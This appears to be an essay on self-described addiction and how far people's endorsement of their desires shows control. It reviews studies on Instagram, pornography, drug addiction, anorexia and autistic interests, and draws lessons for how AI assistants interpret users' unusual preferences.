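Anderson and Wood suspected that people were learning the word "addiction" from the news. They searched American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 that contained "social media addiction" and 50 that contained "social media habit".

One phrase is far more common than the other, but the count can't show that readers got their opinions from it. An article denying that social media addiction exists would still count as using the phrase. The addiction articles also received 71,981 reactions and shares on social media, against 464 for the habit articles. Most of this difference comes from the number of articles, since the averages per article were about 16 and 9.

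The researchers then ran an experiment with 824 adults who used Instagram daily. All first answered questions about their symptoms and habits. A randomly chosen group then read about the US Surgeon General's warning that "frequent, excessive social media use is addictive", and wrote about times when they had felt addicted to Instagram. The comparison group did this task at the end of the survey, after answering the questions about control and blame.

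The group that did the task first rated themselves as more addicted, at 4.15 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.42. The difference is about an eighth of the scale's range. They also felt less in control of their use, blamed themselves and the app more for overuse, and more strongly wanted to use Instagram less. ScienceBlog describes the effects as modest.

The most revealing result is that the group that did the task first also reported more failed past attempts to cut down. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups should have had similar histories. Two minutes of reading and writing can't have changed those histories, so the task must have affected what people remembered or what they counted as an attempt. Failed attempts are among the best signs of lost control, so it is worrying that reports of them are so easy to influence.

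This is a reason for an AI assistant to be careful about how it asks. Asking Ana whether she ever felt addicted to her game could make her more likely to say yes, and to recall a quiet week last spring as a failed attempt to quit. It would do better to ask, before anyone has mentioned addiction, what she did the last time she meant to stop early.

Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) goes further and suggests that talk of addiction may do more harm than the products do. The experiment can't support that, because it measured feelings within a single survey and didn't test whether anyone later used Instagram more or found it harder to stop. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since they had just written about feeling addicted. Anderson and Wood presume that years of news coverage have a larger effect than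 two minutes of reading. That is possible, but people who have heard the word "addiction" for years may have stopped paying attention to it.

It is also unclear whether every effect was bad. Someone who spends three hours a night on Instagram and feels fully in control may be mistaken, and thinking about it could help them realize that. The experiment doesn't show which group judged its own control more accurately.

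The word is also used in court. In January 2026, a trial opened in Los Angeles in proceedings that accuse social media companies of intentionally designing addictive products. The plaintiffs' lawyers compared social media to cigarettes. Techdirt quotes a report that the proceedings included about 1,600 plaintiffs, among them more than 350 families and 250 school districts. TikTok and Snap settled just before the trial. A verdict against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, followed later that year. Such a verdict is about what companies did and doesn't establish whether an ordinary user has lost control, but it is likely to make the word even more familiar.

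### Moral incongruence

People may also call themselves addicted because they think their behavior is wrong. Psychologists use the term moral incongruence for a conflict between a person's behavior and their moral beliefs, and have studied it mostly in people who watch pornography. Grubbs, Perry and colleagues propose in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* that this conflict often explains the feeling of being addicted better than addiction does.

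*Self-reported addiction to pornography in a nationally representative sample* (Grubbs, Kraus and Perry, 2019) surveyed 2,075 American internet users. About 11% of the men and 3% of the women agreed to some extent that they were addicted to pornography. People who watched more were more likely to agree, but so were people who were more religious or whose use conflicted more with their morals.

Religious people did not feel more addicted because they watched more. Grubbs, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Addiction or Transgression?*, found that they watched less, but that their use was more closely tied to calling themselves addicted. A larger study by Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues (2026), *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use*, found a similar pattern for moral disapproval itself, using answers from 66,994 people and comparing 34 countries. A simple model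 of this pattern is

A = a + bU + cM + dUM

where A is how far someone agrees that they are addicted, U is how often they watch, and M is how strongly they disapprove. One more step of use raises A by b + dM. If b were 0.2 and d were 0.1, the same step would add 0.2 for a person with no disapproval and 0.7 for a person whose disapproval was 5. The second person could then feel as addicted as the first while watching much less.

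Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern for problematic use, which researchers measure by asking about symptoms. A symptom questionnaire may therefore not avoid the problem. People who think pornography is wrong have more reason to try to quit, so they have more chances to fail. They are also more likely to feel bad about using it or to argue with a partner who shares their beliefs.

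Moral incongruence probably has less effect on whether people feel addicted to activities other than pornography. In *Frequency of use, moral incongruence and religiosity*, Lewczuk surveyed Polish adults and found that moral incongruence was also associated with feeling addicted to social networks (β = 0.18), games and the internet in general (both 0.16). When moral incongruence rose by one standard deviation, feeling addicted rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. How often people watched pornography predicted feeling addicted to it much more strongly (β = 0.43). Still, a man whose parents taught him that games are a waste of time might call himself addicted after a few evenings of play.

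Moral conflict doesn't explain every case. *Identification and comprehensive characterization of moral disapproval and behavioral dysregulation-based pornography-use profiles* (Bőthe, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2025) sorted people from 42 countries into six groups. Two had an increased risk of problematic use, and one of these did not disapprove of pornography.

*The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment* of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder state that distress that comes only from moral or religious concerns is not enough for a diagnosis. They also warn that some people seek treatment for a normal or even low level of sexual behavior.

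Suppose a man watches pornography twice a month, believes it is wrong, and tells an assistant he is addicted. He may be mistaken about the addiction and still be right that he doesn't want to watch. His disapproval is evidence that he disowns the desire, whether or not he could stop. If he asks for help blocking certain websites, the assistant can help without deciding whether he has a disorder. It would be a mistake to tell him only that his use is normal, or to record him as unable to control himself and later use that as a reason to override his other requests.

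### People with symptoms who don't use the word

People who call themselves addicted may have few symptoms, and others with many symptoms may never call themselves addicted. *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement* (Széll, Pócs and colleagues, 2026) compared symptoms with self-identification in a 2018 online survey of Hungarian adults. Respondents answered questions about ten symptoms adapted from the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders, then said whether they considered themselves addicted to pornography.

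| | Four or more symptoms | Three or fewer symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Called themselves addicted | 152 | 118 |
| Did not | 267 | 8,163 |

Of the people who called themselves addicted, 56.3% reached the threshold of four symptoms, compared with about 3% of those who didn't call themselves addicted. The other 43.7% were below it. Calling oneself addicted was therefore good evidence of symptoms, though far from proof.

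People who did not consider themselves addicted could still have several symptoms. They made up 63.7% of the people with four or more. Of the 53 people who watched pornography at least five times a day, 37.7% called themselves addicted. Some of the rest may have simply enjoyed what they were doing, as Ana did, while others may have been ashamed or may not have noticed how many problems they had. Martín-María says that people addicted to drugs may take a long time to realize that they have a problem, or never realize it. Rincón says that patients rarely come to a clinic complaining of an addiction to Instagram, and that the problem usually comes to light alongside another one, such as anxiety or depression.

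These numbers have the usual weaknesses of symptom counts. The participants were 23 years old on average and two-thirds were women, so they don't represent Hungarian adults. They also answered the question about addiction right after the ten questions about symptoms, which may have influenced their answer, as the Instagram experiment suggests.

Széll and colleagues also looked at who used the label without having many symptoms. Most of these 118 people were men (83.9%), and they watched more pornography than people without a problem. They were no more religious than those people, but Széll and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as evidence against moral incongruence. The survey measured how closely people followed religious norms, but not whether they disapproved of pornography. The average answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the sample included few very religious people.

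### Unwanted use without a disorder

Anderson and Wood may well be right that most people are not addicted to Instagram, but it doesn't follow that people want to use it as much as they do. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, they themselves write that social media habits can drift away from people's original reasons for using an app and conflict with their other goals. They recommend changing the cues that trigger a habit, for example by turning off notifications, because willpower alone is a poor way to control a strong habit.

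Economists have looked for unwanted use without asking anyone whether they were addicted. In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment in which people could choose limits on their own use, and attributed part of social media use to problems of self-control. Someone who always stops as planned has little reason to set a limit, so choosing one is useful evidence of unwanted use.

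Suppose a woman spends 75 minutes a day on Instagram but has set herself a limit of 30. By her own standard, 45 of those minutes, or 60% of her use, are unwanted. She may still feel fine on a day without the app, do well at work and score 10 out of 30 on the symptom scale. A clinician would be right to say that she isn't addicted, but an assistant would be wrong to conclude that she wants to spend all 75 minutes there and to fill her evening with more of what she usually watches.

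Limits can mislead too. She may have set hers out of curiosity, or chosen one that seemed too strict a few days later. She might also have a good reason to go over it, such as looking at a friend's wedding photos. Some people who need a limit will never set one, because they don't expect to have trouble stopping.

A limit still has an advantage over the word "addicted", because it specifies how much use the person wants. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to remind her after 30 minutes. The assistant can do this without diagnosing her or guessing which of her desires are cravings, because it is following her instruction. If she then says she wants another 20 minutes, her two statements conflict, and the assistant can't work out which one to follow by calling her addicted or not addicted.

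## Whether endorsing a desire shows that it is not a compulsion

The woman with a 30-minute limit on Instagram has given her assistant two conflicting statements, and it could simply ask which one she stands by. That would leave the judgment with her. A rule of deferring to what users endorse would also protect people like Ana, who wants something unusual very strongly and is glad that she does. The argument for such a rule is short:

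1. An assistant should serve the desires that a person endorses.
2. This person endorses this desire.
3. So the assistant should serve this desire, however odd or intense it is.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. If we accept it, we have a reason to help Ana play, but because none of its premises concern control, it doesn't support the belief that she could stop.

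The claim that an assistant should serve endorsed desires needs exceptions, whatever one thinks about compulsion. An assistant shouldn't help someone commit burglary, even if they endorse their desire to do it, and it may refuse to help someone do something likely to kill them. These refusals are based on harm, whereas overriding a desire as a compulsion relies on a claim about what the user really wants. Foddy and Savulescu (2006) make a similar distinction about drug laws in *Addiction and Autonomy*, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict drug users' liberty must appeal to harm and paternalism, not to false claims that addicts lack free will. This is good advice for assistants too, because a user can dispute a claim about danger with evidence but has little way to dispute an assistant's claim to know what they really want.

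It is hard to establish that a person endorses a desire, because people can endorse one on a whim, for a single evening, or only while a craving lasts.

### Endorsement without control

A person can endorse a compulsion, as Frankfurt's willing addict does. Frankfurt thinks that the addict's will is not free, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will. His desire moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. We can therefore learn from his endorsement what he wants, but not what would happen if he wanted something else.

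Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that theories of moral responsibility that usually agree have different implications for the two addicts. The addicts are alike if responsibility depends on control, since neither has any, but they differ if it depends on whether an action expresses the person's self.

An assistant also has to distinguish endorsing a desire from being able to stop acting on it. Suppose Carl plays as much as Ana and is just as glad of it, but could not stop if he tried. If he asks for a tournament schedule, his endorsement is a good reason to make one. But the assistant would be wrong to reassure his sister that he can quit whenever he likes, or to assume that he will need no help if he changes his mind next year.

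It would also be hard to find out whether Carl lacks control. Science Trends' *Is Addictive Behavior Compulsive?* quotes a minimal definition of compulsion by Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health. On this definition, drug use is compulsive when people have a diminished ability to control it even when illness or job loss should motivate a rational person to stop, if that person is "willing and able" to exert control. But Carl isn't willing. If he keeps playing after losing his job, he may only care more about the game. No one could learn whether he can stop unless he tried, and he has no reason to try.

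Endorsement is still some evidence of control, because many people hate their compulsions. Suppose nine in ten people with a strong preference endorse it, and three in ten people with a compulsion do. Learning that someone endorses a desire would then triple the odds that it is a preference. If eight in ten people with compulsions endorsed them, the odds would rise by only an eighth. Nobody has good figures for these rates, and philosophers disagree about whether willing addicts, who endorse their addiction, are rare.

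### Watson's objection

Frankfurt wanted to explain how one of two conflicting desires can be more truly a person's own, and his answer was that the person has a second-order desire to act on it. The philosopher Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have this authority. It is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict adds a competitor without giving any of the desires special status. Someone might not care which of their second-order desires prevails, just as they might not care which first-order desire does.

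Adding further orders of desire doesn't help. Suppose Ben wants to play and wishes he didn't. He also thinks he is too hard on himself, so he wants to lose that wish. If the highest desire always had authority, his assistant should help him play tonight. If he then felt ashamed of making excuses, it should go back to helping him quit.

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work need not ask whether they want to want this. Watson replied that it is arbitrary to refuse to consider higher-order desires. And if the decisive commitment matters, rather than the second-order desire, then the second-order desire is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves to a course of action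 directly.

In a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to stop evaluating one's desires with the decision to stop checking a sum. Someone who is confident of the result after checking it can reasonably stop, even though they could check again. This answers the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but it doesn't give endorsement as much authority as the argument for deference needs, because a person can be confident of a wrong total. Frankfurt also conceded in 1971 that people may form their second-order desires capriciously, without serious thought. Whether a person's endorsement deserves respect as their considered view therefore depends partly on how they reached it.

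Watson proposed looking at what people value instead. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without thinking there is anything good about doing so. Watson suggested that a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, they would say make up a good and defensible life. He also thought that people usually ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and rarely ask which desires they want to act on. An assistant would do well to focus on the first question, since most users could say whether tournament play is worth their evenings, but few have a view on whether they want to want it.

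Watson's account doesn't favor sober pursuits over enjoyable ones. He noted that people value eating and sex largely because they have appetites for them, and that such activities may be among the most worthwhile in a person's life. So Ana can value the game even if her only reason is that she loves playing it.

Watson thought that compulsive desires are more or less independent of a person's values, as when a kleptomaniac steals things he sees no point in having. But he admitted in a footnote that the difference between valuing and desiring does not separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. A man who values his health but takes a third slice of cake acts against his values, though he could probably have refused it. So conflict with a person's values isn't enough to show a compulsion.

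### The liberal account of addiction

Some philosophers doubt that addicts lack control at all. Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, argued that the evidence for reduced self-control is weak and that popular theories of addiction contain an unjustified bias about how people ought to live. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, quote the three claims that make up their view:

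1. we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire;
2. we do not know whether an addict acts autonomously when taking drugs;
3. addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites.

Foddy and Savulescu argue that changes in the brain don't show that addiction is a disease, since sugar, sex and gambling change the brain too, and nobody thinks that regularly eating sugar is a brain disease. They also argue that addicts can choose, because most give up by 35 and many stop for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy. Addicts often say that they can't help themselves, but Foddy and Savulescu reply that they are under great social pressure to say so, because the worst thing an addict could admit is that she took the drug because she enjoyed it. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) grants that addicts may have poor self-control, but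 says that this is part of the human condition and not a disease.

The comparison with sugar is a good objection to inferring a disease from a change in the brain. It doesn't show that addicts have normal control, since some people may have lost control of eating sugar too. The argument from recovery is also limited, because even if most addicts stop by 35, some do not, and those who stop may have found it extremely hard.

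The liberal account would still be a useful corrective for an assistant. Someone who uses a drug every weekend, enjoys it and has no wish to stop may value it more than other people do. But not knowing whether addicts are autonomous doesn't by itself justify treating them as autonomous. We would also need a reason to think that wrongly interfering is worse than wrongly standing aside, which may often be true for an assistant that knows little about its user.

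Kennett and colleagues tested the role of pleasure by interviewing 69 people about their addictions. Participants talked freely about enjoying drugs. One said that he loved using and would still be doing it if he could do it successfully, but disliked what came with it. Participants also said that over time the pleasure faded and they increasingly resented what drug use did to other things they cared about. Kennett and colleagues conclude that pleasure often explains how people become addicted but explains less clearly why they continue.

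A defender of the liberal account could say that the participants told interviewers an acceptable story. The psychiatrist Theodore Dalrymple reported that drug users described their addiction to him as involuntary suffering, then talked to one another in the hallway about pleasure. Kennett and colleagues reply that what people tell their peers is not obviously more reliable, and that someone with mixed feelings can sincerely say different things to different listeners. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who relies on endorsement. Ben might be sincere both when he boasts to his teammates at midnight and when he asks his assistant for help quitting at breakfast.

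Kennett and colleagues also suspect that the two sides have different people in mind. Many heavy users stop when they take on new interests and responsibilities, and the liberal account may be true of them. Clinicians mostly worry about a smaller group who don't stop.

### Hard to resist, but not irresistible

The best reply to the liberal account accepts that addicts respond to incentives. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) point out that anesthesiologists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up drugs when they face random tests and would lose their jobs if they failed. Smokers on planes wait until they land. Holton and Berridge infer that addictive desires are very difficult, but not impossible, to resist. Control can therefore be seriously reduced without being absent, so evidence that people sometimes resist does not show that their control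 is unimpaired.

They also dispute the claim that addictive desires are appetites for pleasure. They argue that addiction involves a kind of wanting that can occur without liking, or even any expectation of liking. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which Cindy Wyvell taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, played them a sound that came with free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which increases the release of the chemical messenger dopamine, into some of the rats' brains and tested the rats with no sugar available.

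Without the sound, the injected rats pressed the lever no more than the others. When the sound came on, they pressed it more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than rats that had heard the same sound without the drug. The effect stopped when the sound did. Judging by their facial reactions to sugar, the injected rats didn't enjoy it more. Holton and Berridge conclude that dopamine had made the rats want sugar more without making them like it more or expect to like it more. Other researchers think that dopamine signals mainly help animals learn what to expect, but that would not easily explain why the effect came and went with the sound.

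If some human addicts are in a similar state, they can want a drug intensely while believing it is worthless. Holton and Berridge add that such a desire is more like an intention than like one consideration among others, because it leads to action unless the person stops it.

Holton and Berridge's argument from relapse is weaker. They say that if addiction were an ordinary choice, people who had been through withdrawal and knew the consequences should be the least likely to take the drug again. In fact, they are much more likely to take it than people who never started. But a former chess player is also more likely to play chess next week than someone who never learned. Relapse is puzzling only in people who sincerely wanted to be free of the drug, and those are the people Holton and Berridge have in mind.

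The evidence comes from studies of drugs and of rats with drugs in their brains, so it is uncertain how much applies to games or phones. The paper *The Addict in Us all*, which defends the same theory, presents addiction as an extreme case of something everyone faces, since people without addictions also have desires that persist when they judge the object worthless. On this view, no sharp boundary separates a craving from an ordinary unruly desire. An assistant couldn't tell whether Ben has a compulsion by asking if he has ever wanted to play without enjoying it, because almost everyone who owns a phone has had a similar experience.

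Still, Holton and Berridge give a reason to treat control separately from endorsement. A desire insulated from a person's judgment will persist whether or not they approve of it, and if they do approve, they may never notice that it is insulated.

### Willing addicts whose values have changed

Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, thinks that Foddy and Savulescu are probably right about many addicts, who take drugs because they truly want to. He denies that this makes their drug use fully autonomous. His account concerns people with severe addictions, and it goes like this:

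1. A person uses a drug to manage their feelings, for example to calm anxiety.
2. Everything connected with the drug becomes more emotionally important to them, and everything else becomes less so.
3. Over time, they stop valuing hobbies, friends or work that compete with the drug.
4. When the drug wears off, the bad feelings return, often worse than before, and the person takes more of it.

The person may end up with a sincere and stable preference for drugs. They aren't fighting a temptation, because their values have changed to fit what they do. Henden calls this a loss of control over how the preference formed. To support the claim that many addicts are willing, he cites an American estimate for 2006. Of the 21.1 million people classified as needing treatment for substance use but not receiving it, only 4.5% thought they needed it. That figure leaves out people who were in treatment,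 and some of the people it includes may have had enough control not to need any.

But every absorbing pursuit crowds out others. New parents lose interest in parties, and Ana has probably let some friendships lapse. Henden has a better criterion in the last step of his account, where the person takes the drug to feel better but feels worse because of it, and so fails by their own standards. He also appeals to socially shared norms, such as how long people should grieve. An assistant should be much more wary of these, because they already make a woman who plays a video game 35 hours a week suspect.

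### Anorexia and "pathological values"

Anorexia nervosa is a harder case for the endorsement test, because people can value the illness. The psychiatrists Jacinta Tan and Anne Stewart and the medical ethicist Tony Hope interviewed young women with anorexia, in studies published from 2003 onwards. Some understood the medical facts and could reason about them, but cared more about being thin than about their health or even survival. Some saw anorexia as part of who they were and could hardly imagine themselves without it.

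If an assistant should help with any desire a person endorses, it should help a woman with anorexia who endorses her desire to eat less. Hardly anyone would accept this. The danger to her life is enough to justify refusing, and an assistant can refuse and urge her to get medical help without claiming that she doesn't mean what she says. But the danger doesn't explain why many people also feel that she is not speaking entirely for herself. Tan and her colleagues used the term "pathological values" for values that come from a mental disorder, and suggested that such values might undermine a person's competence to refuse treatment.

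The term "pathological values" is risky if observers apply it to any values they don't understand. People tend to assume that other people's true selves share their own values, so a criterion for pathological values should not depend on content alone. Hunger strikers put a cause above survival, and some mountaineers accept a high risk of death, but neither group is ill for that reason.

Another approach could be to look at where a value came from. A woman who never cared about her weight before she fell ill has more reason to suspect her present values than someone who has always held them. But people's values also change when they fall in love or join a religion, and few people would say that the old values are always the real ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) suggests considering people's preferences about how their preferences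 form. Most people accept being changed by learning, but not by manipulation or an addiction that someone else induced. This helps when a person would object to how they came to want something, but not when a patient approves of the change, since her approval may be a product of the illness.

If many patients say after recovering that what they said while ill came from the illness, that is a further reason to doubt the values of those who are still ill. It isn't conclusive, because people who leave a religion may say much the same about their faith. An assistant also can't wait for a user to recover before it answers.

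Watson noticed the related problem that some desires temporarily distort a person's judgment. The person thinks the object of the desire is good only while they feel the desire, and considers it a mistake before and after. Someone who orders another drink at midnight can compare that judgment with their judgment the next morning. With anorexia, the distortion may last for years, and the person may have no calm period to compare it with.

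The most promising sign, from Henden's account, is that acting on the value keeps defeating the person's purpose in holding it. Suppose a woman believes she will feel safe once she reaches a certain weight, but each time she reaches her target, she feels no safer and sets a lower one. This pattern can be described without judging what she ought to want. But many ambitious people also move their targets, so this sign alone is not enough to call a value pathological. It is more convincing if the value also appeared with the illness, and if she can't revise it when her own reasons for it fail.

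Even this combination requires detailed knowledge of a person's history, which clinicians can gather over months but an assistant usually can't. An assistant can act on serious danger, but when there is none, as with Ana's games, a suspicion that someone's values are pathological is a poor reason to override them.

### When the wish to stop is weak or borrowed

People can endorse desires that they perhaps shouldn't trust, but they can also give too much weight to a faint wish to be different. For example, a woman might have written fan fiction nearly every evening for ten years. She loves it and has good friends through it, but she slightly wishes she preferred serious novels, because her father used to say that stories about other people's characters were a waste of a good mind.

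Her wish about her desire to write is of a higher order than the desire itself. An assistant that always served the higher-order preference would start steering her towards serious novels. Franklin and colleagues reject this rule in a footnote, saying that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order one. Like Watson, they doubt that a desire has authority just because it is about another desire.

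An obvious alternative is to weigh the two by strength. The assistant would side with the wish to stop only if

w × m > f

where f is the strength of the desire, m the strength of the wish to be without it, and w the extra weight that a higher-order wish deserves. If the woman's desire to write is 9 and her wish to stop is 1, the assistant would support the writing unless w were greater than 9.

But this rule can fail badly with a compulsion. According to Henden, Steve Matthews and Jeanette Kennett suggest that many addicts become resigned after years of failing to quit. They still think another life would be better, but no longer believe they can have it. If Ben became resigned, his wish to stop might also fall to 1 while his desire to play stayed at 9. No value of w would then distinguish him from the writer. The strength of a craving is part of the problem, so it shouldn't count fully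 as a reason to satisfy the craving.

Asking why they wish to stop would be more useful. Ben could name the exam he failed and the mornings he slept through. The writer might find that she has no complaint of her own. Watson gives the example of a person who was raised to believe that people should always avoid divorce and still recoils from it, but no longer sees any reason to stay married. In his view, this person doesn't value avoiding divorce, even though they would feel guilty about leaving.

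A wish learned from someone else can still have worth, since people learn most of their values from others. A man whose parents taught him not to gamble may now have excellent reasons of his own, and the test is whether he would defend the wish today. The same test applies to his desire to gamble, which he may have picked up from friends or an advertisement.

If the writer mentions her wish in passing, the assistant should not suggest changing how she spends her evenings. If she asks for help reading more novels, it can recommend one and need not treat the writing as something to cure.

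### Now, over time and after reflection

Whether someone endorses a desire can depend on when one asks. Ben's plan to study for his exam on Thursday is an example. Economists and psychologists often describe such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, and then more slowly:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures impatience. Suppose a day of gaming on Thursday is worth 40 to Ben, studying instead brings an exam result worth 100 three days later, and k is 1 per day.

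| When Ben considers it | Value of playing | Value of studying |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 20 |
| Thursday | 40 | 25 |

On Tuesday Ben would rather study, and on Thursday he would rather play. Henden reports that the philosopher Neil Levy uses this pattern to explain how addicts can take drugs because they want to and still lack autonomy. On Levy's account, their judgment shifts along with their desire. On Thursday, Ben may sincerely think that playing is best, and he will endorse it if his assistant asks. That endorsement is therefore poor evidence of what he wants overall. Racine similarly argues in *The voluntary nature of decision making in addiction* that an addicted person's choices can be more voluntary at some times than at others, so a single assessment may not hold for long.

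Asking on several days would reveal the conflict, but not always which side to take. A manager might plan every Monday to work through Sunday, and every Sunday take his children to the park instead. By the logic of the table, the trip to the park is a lapse, yet he may be glad of it for the rest of his life. Franklin and colleagues note that people can feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so a calm plan made far in advance isn't necessarily more authentic.

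Stability is also a limited test. According to Henden, Levy accepts that an addict who always or usually prefers to take the drug has no impairment of autonomy. If that is right, neither Carl nor a patient who has valued her anorexia every day for years has impaired autonomy. Stable endorsement rules out a passing whim or a preference that reverses every night, but a lasting condition can also produce stable endorsement.

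Many theorists therefore prefer to ask what people would want after reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that this standard already relies on preferences about how to decide, since some people trust a decision they have reasoned out and others trust one that felt right when they made it. The standard is also a problem in practice, because if Ana disagrees with an assistant's prediction of what she would want after ideal reflection, the assistant can always answer that she hasn't reflected enough.

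It is safer for an assistant to help people reflect than to guess what they would conclude. It could tell Ana accurately how few professional players earn a living, give her a few weeks to think, and then accept her decision. The woman with the Instagram limit could tell her assistant on a quiet Sunday what to do when she asks for more time in the evening. If she says on three Sundays in a row that 30 minutes is too strict, the assistant should drop the limit.

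## How unusual preferences are misread by people and by AI assistants

Suppose an assistant asks Ana to think about her gaming, and she says she loves the tournaments but sometimes misses having free weekends. If the assistant concludes that free weekends are what she really wants, it may start steering her away from the game, although she has only expressed a regret that comes with most commitments. People listening to a friend with mixed feelings also have to judge which feeling reflects what the friend really wants, and they tend to judge by their own values.

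### The good true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people decide what belongs to someone's "true self", the person they supposedly are deep down. In the first of three studies, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in changes in behavior for the better than in changes for the worse. Similarly, readers of *A Christmas Carol* may feel that Scrooge discovers who he really is when he stops being a miser and becomes generous, but few people would think that of a generous man who became a miser.

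In the second study, participants' own moral values influenced what they took to be another person's true self. One example used in this research is a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to find his true self in the attraction, while conservatives were more likely to find it in the belief. In the third study, people favored the side they thought good whether it was a belief or a feeling, so they were apparently not following a general rule, such as that considered beliefs are more truly a person's own than urges. Participants seem to have relied largely on their own values rather than asking, as Watson would have, what the man himself values.

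Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies in 2025, and FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online record of replications, classes the result as successful. But the effect was smaller. In the original first study, the difference between good and bad changes accounted for 39% of the variation in participants' forced choices, excluding variation due to other factors in the design, compared with 20% in the replication. The confidence intervals (25% to 51%, and 16% to 23%) don't overlap, so the original study probably overstated the effect, but 20% is still large by the usual standards of psychology.

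Suppose an observer thinks video games are a waste of time. When Ana mentions free weekends, he believes she is revealing what she really wants. Her desire to play then seems like something that has taken hold of her, and the stronger it is, the more it looks like a compulsion. He has reached this view without learning whether she can control her playing. If she played the cello instead, he might attribute the same remark to tiredness.

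Asking him to consider only whether Ana could stop might not help much. In related experiments, people's belief in a good true self also influenced whether they thought someone had shown weakness of will. His low opinion of the game could therefore affect how he judges her control, as well as what he thinks she really wants.

These experiments are limited because participants read short descriptions of strangers, and people who know Ana well may judge her more accurately. The experiments also dealt with moral good and bad, whereas many people who disapprove of gaming think it foolish, not wicked. And the observer will sometimes be right. If he met Ben, he would think the wish to quit reflected the real Ben, and Ben would agree. But the observer would be right because he and Ben happen to dislike the same thing.

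### Autistic people's intense interests

Clinicians and researchers have often disagreed with autistic people about what an unusual preference means. According to *Special Interests in Autism*, around 75% to 95% of autistic people have an intense interest in a particular subject, in adulthood as well as childhood. Researchers call this a special or circumscribed interest. *Autistic interests* gives examples such as train schedules, ceiling fans and washing machines, and mentions a 12-year-old boy who talked nonstop about airplane windows.

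DSM-5 lists highly restricted interests that are "abnormal in intensity or focus" among the symptoms of autism. They are one of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behavior, and a diagnosis requires at least two of the four. It also requires lasting difficulties in social communication and significant impairment. A passion for storm drains is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, however odd it seems. Such an interest can also help clinicians recognize autism without being harmful or needing treatment.

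For a long time, researchers focused on the harm that autistic people's special interests might do. According to *Special Interests in Autism*, they suggested that the interests interfere with social life and cause difficulties between parents and children, and they rarely asked autistic people for their own views. Many studies relied on parents' reports and asked about problems. The usual terms, "circumscribed" and "restricted", may also be misleading, since more recent research has found that the interests cover a wide range of topics and that people often have several at once.

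Autistic adults describe their interests more favorably. In the interviews reported in *Typical versus delayed speech onset influences verbal reporting of autistic interests*, they said their interests helped them get a job, understand relations among people, avoid boredom and earn respect. *Autistic interests* summarizes other research in which the interests supported people's autonomy and made them feel personally validated. These accounts correct the earlier picture, but they are also biased. Adults who can talk at length about an interest may have had an easier time with it than a child with a severe intellectual disability. Parents also see things that a person absorbed in an interest may not notice.

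Rachel Grove and colleagues surveyed autistic adults in 2018 and found that special interests were associated with higher well-being and greater satisfaction with leisure and social contact, but very intense engagement was associated with lower well-being. These associations don't establish that the interests are good for people in moderation and harmful in excess.

Another explanation is that people turn to their interests when they feel bad. *Effects of nonsocial and circumscribed interest images on neural mechanisms* suggests that this may partly account for the link between greater engagement and problems such as anxiety. For example, a man might read old railway timetables for an hour on a calm day and for five hours on an anxious one, because they calm him down. A survey would find that he reads most when he is most anxious, but taking the timetables away would probably make him more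 anxious. The same paper also suggests that the interests could do harm by taking up so much attention that the person finds it hard to turn to anything else.

*Autistic interests* cites a good deal of writing on intense interests that disrupted family life and learning at school. But some of this disruption affects other people. A boy who talks about airplane windows at every meal may exhaust his family, and they can reasonably ask for a break, but their exhaustion doesn't show that he is suffering. He has a problem of his own if he wants to go to a friend's party but can't stop looking at his pictures of windows. If he would rather look at the pictures, his parents may wish he had other tastes, but there is no sign that he has lost control.

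An AI assistant could easily make the parents' mistake. A system that looked for unusual patterns would flag a man who asks about 1950s train timetables every night for three months. That would show only that his behavior is rare, not that he has lost control of it or come to harm.

### Social deviance and the DSM-5 definition

The American Psychiatric Association's general definition of a mental disorder, in the DSM-5, should protect people with unusual preferences. It excludes socially deviant behavior (for example political, religious or sexual) and conflicts that are mainly between an individual and society, unless the deviance or conflict results from a dysfunction in the individual. The association has reason to be careful about this, because it classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973.

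The exception for dysfunction is necessary because people with disorders can also behave in deviant ways. But it allows circular reasoning, as the exclusion for willful choice did. An observer who dislikes Ana's decision to give up medicine could treat the decision itself as evidence of a dysfunction, so the clause protects her only if clinicians look for other evidence.

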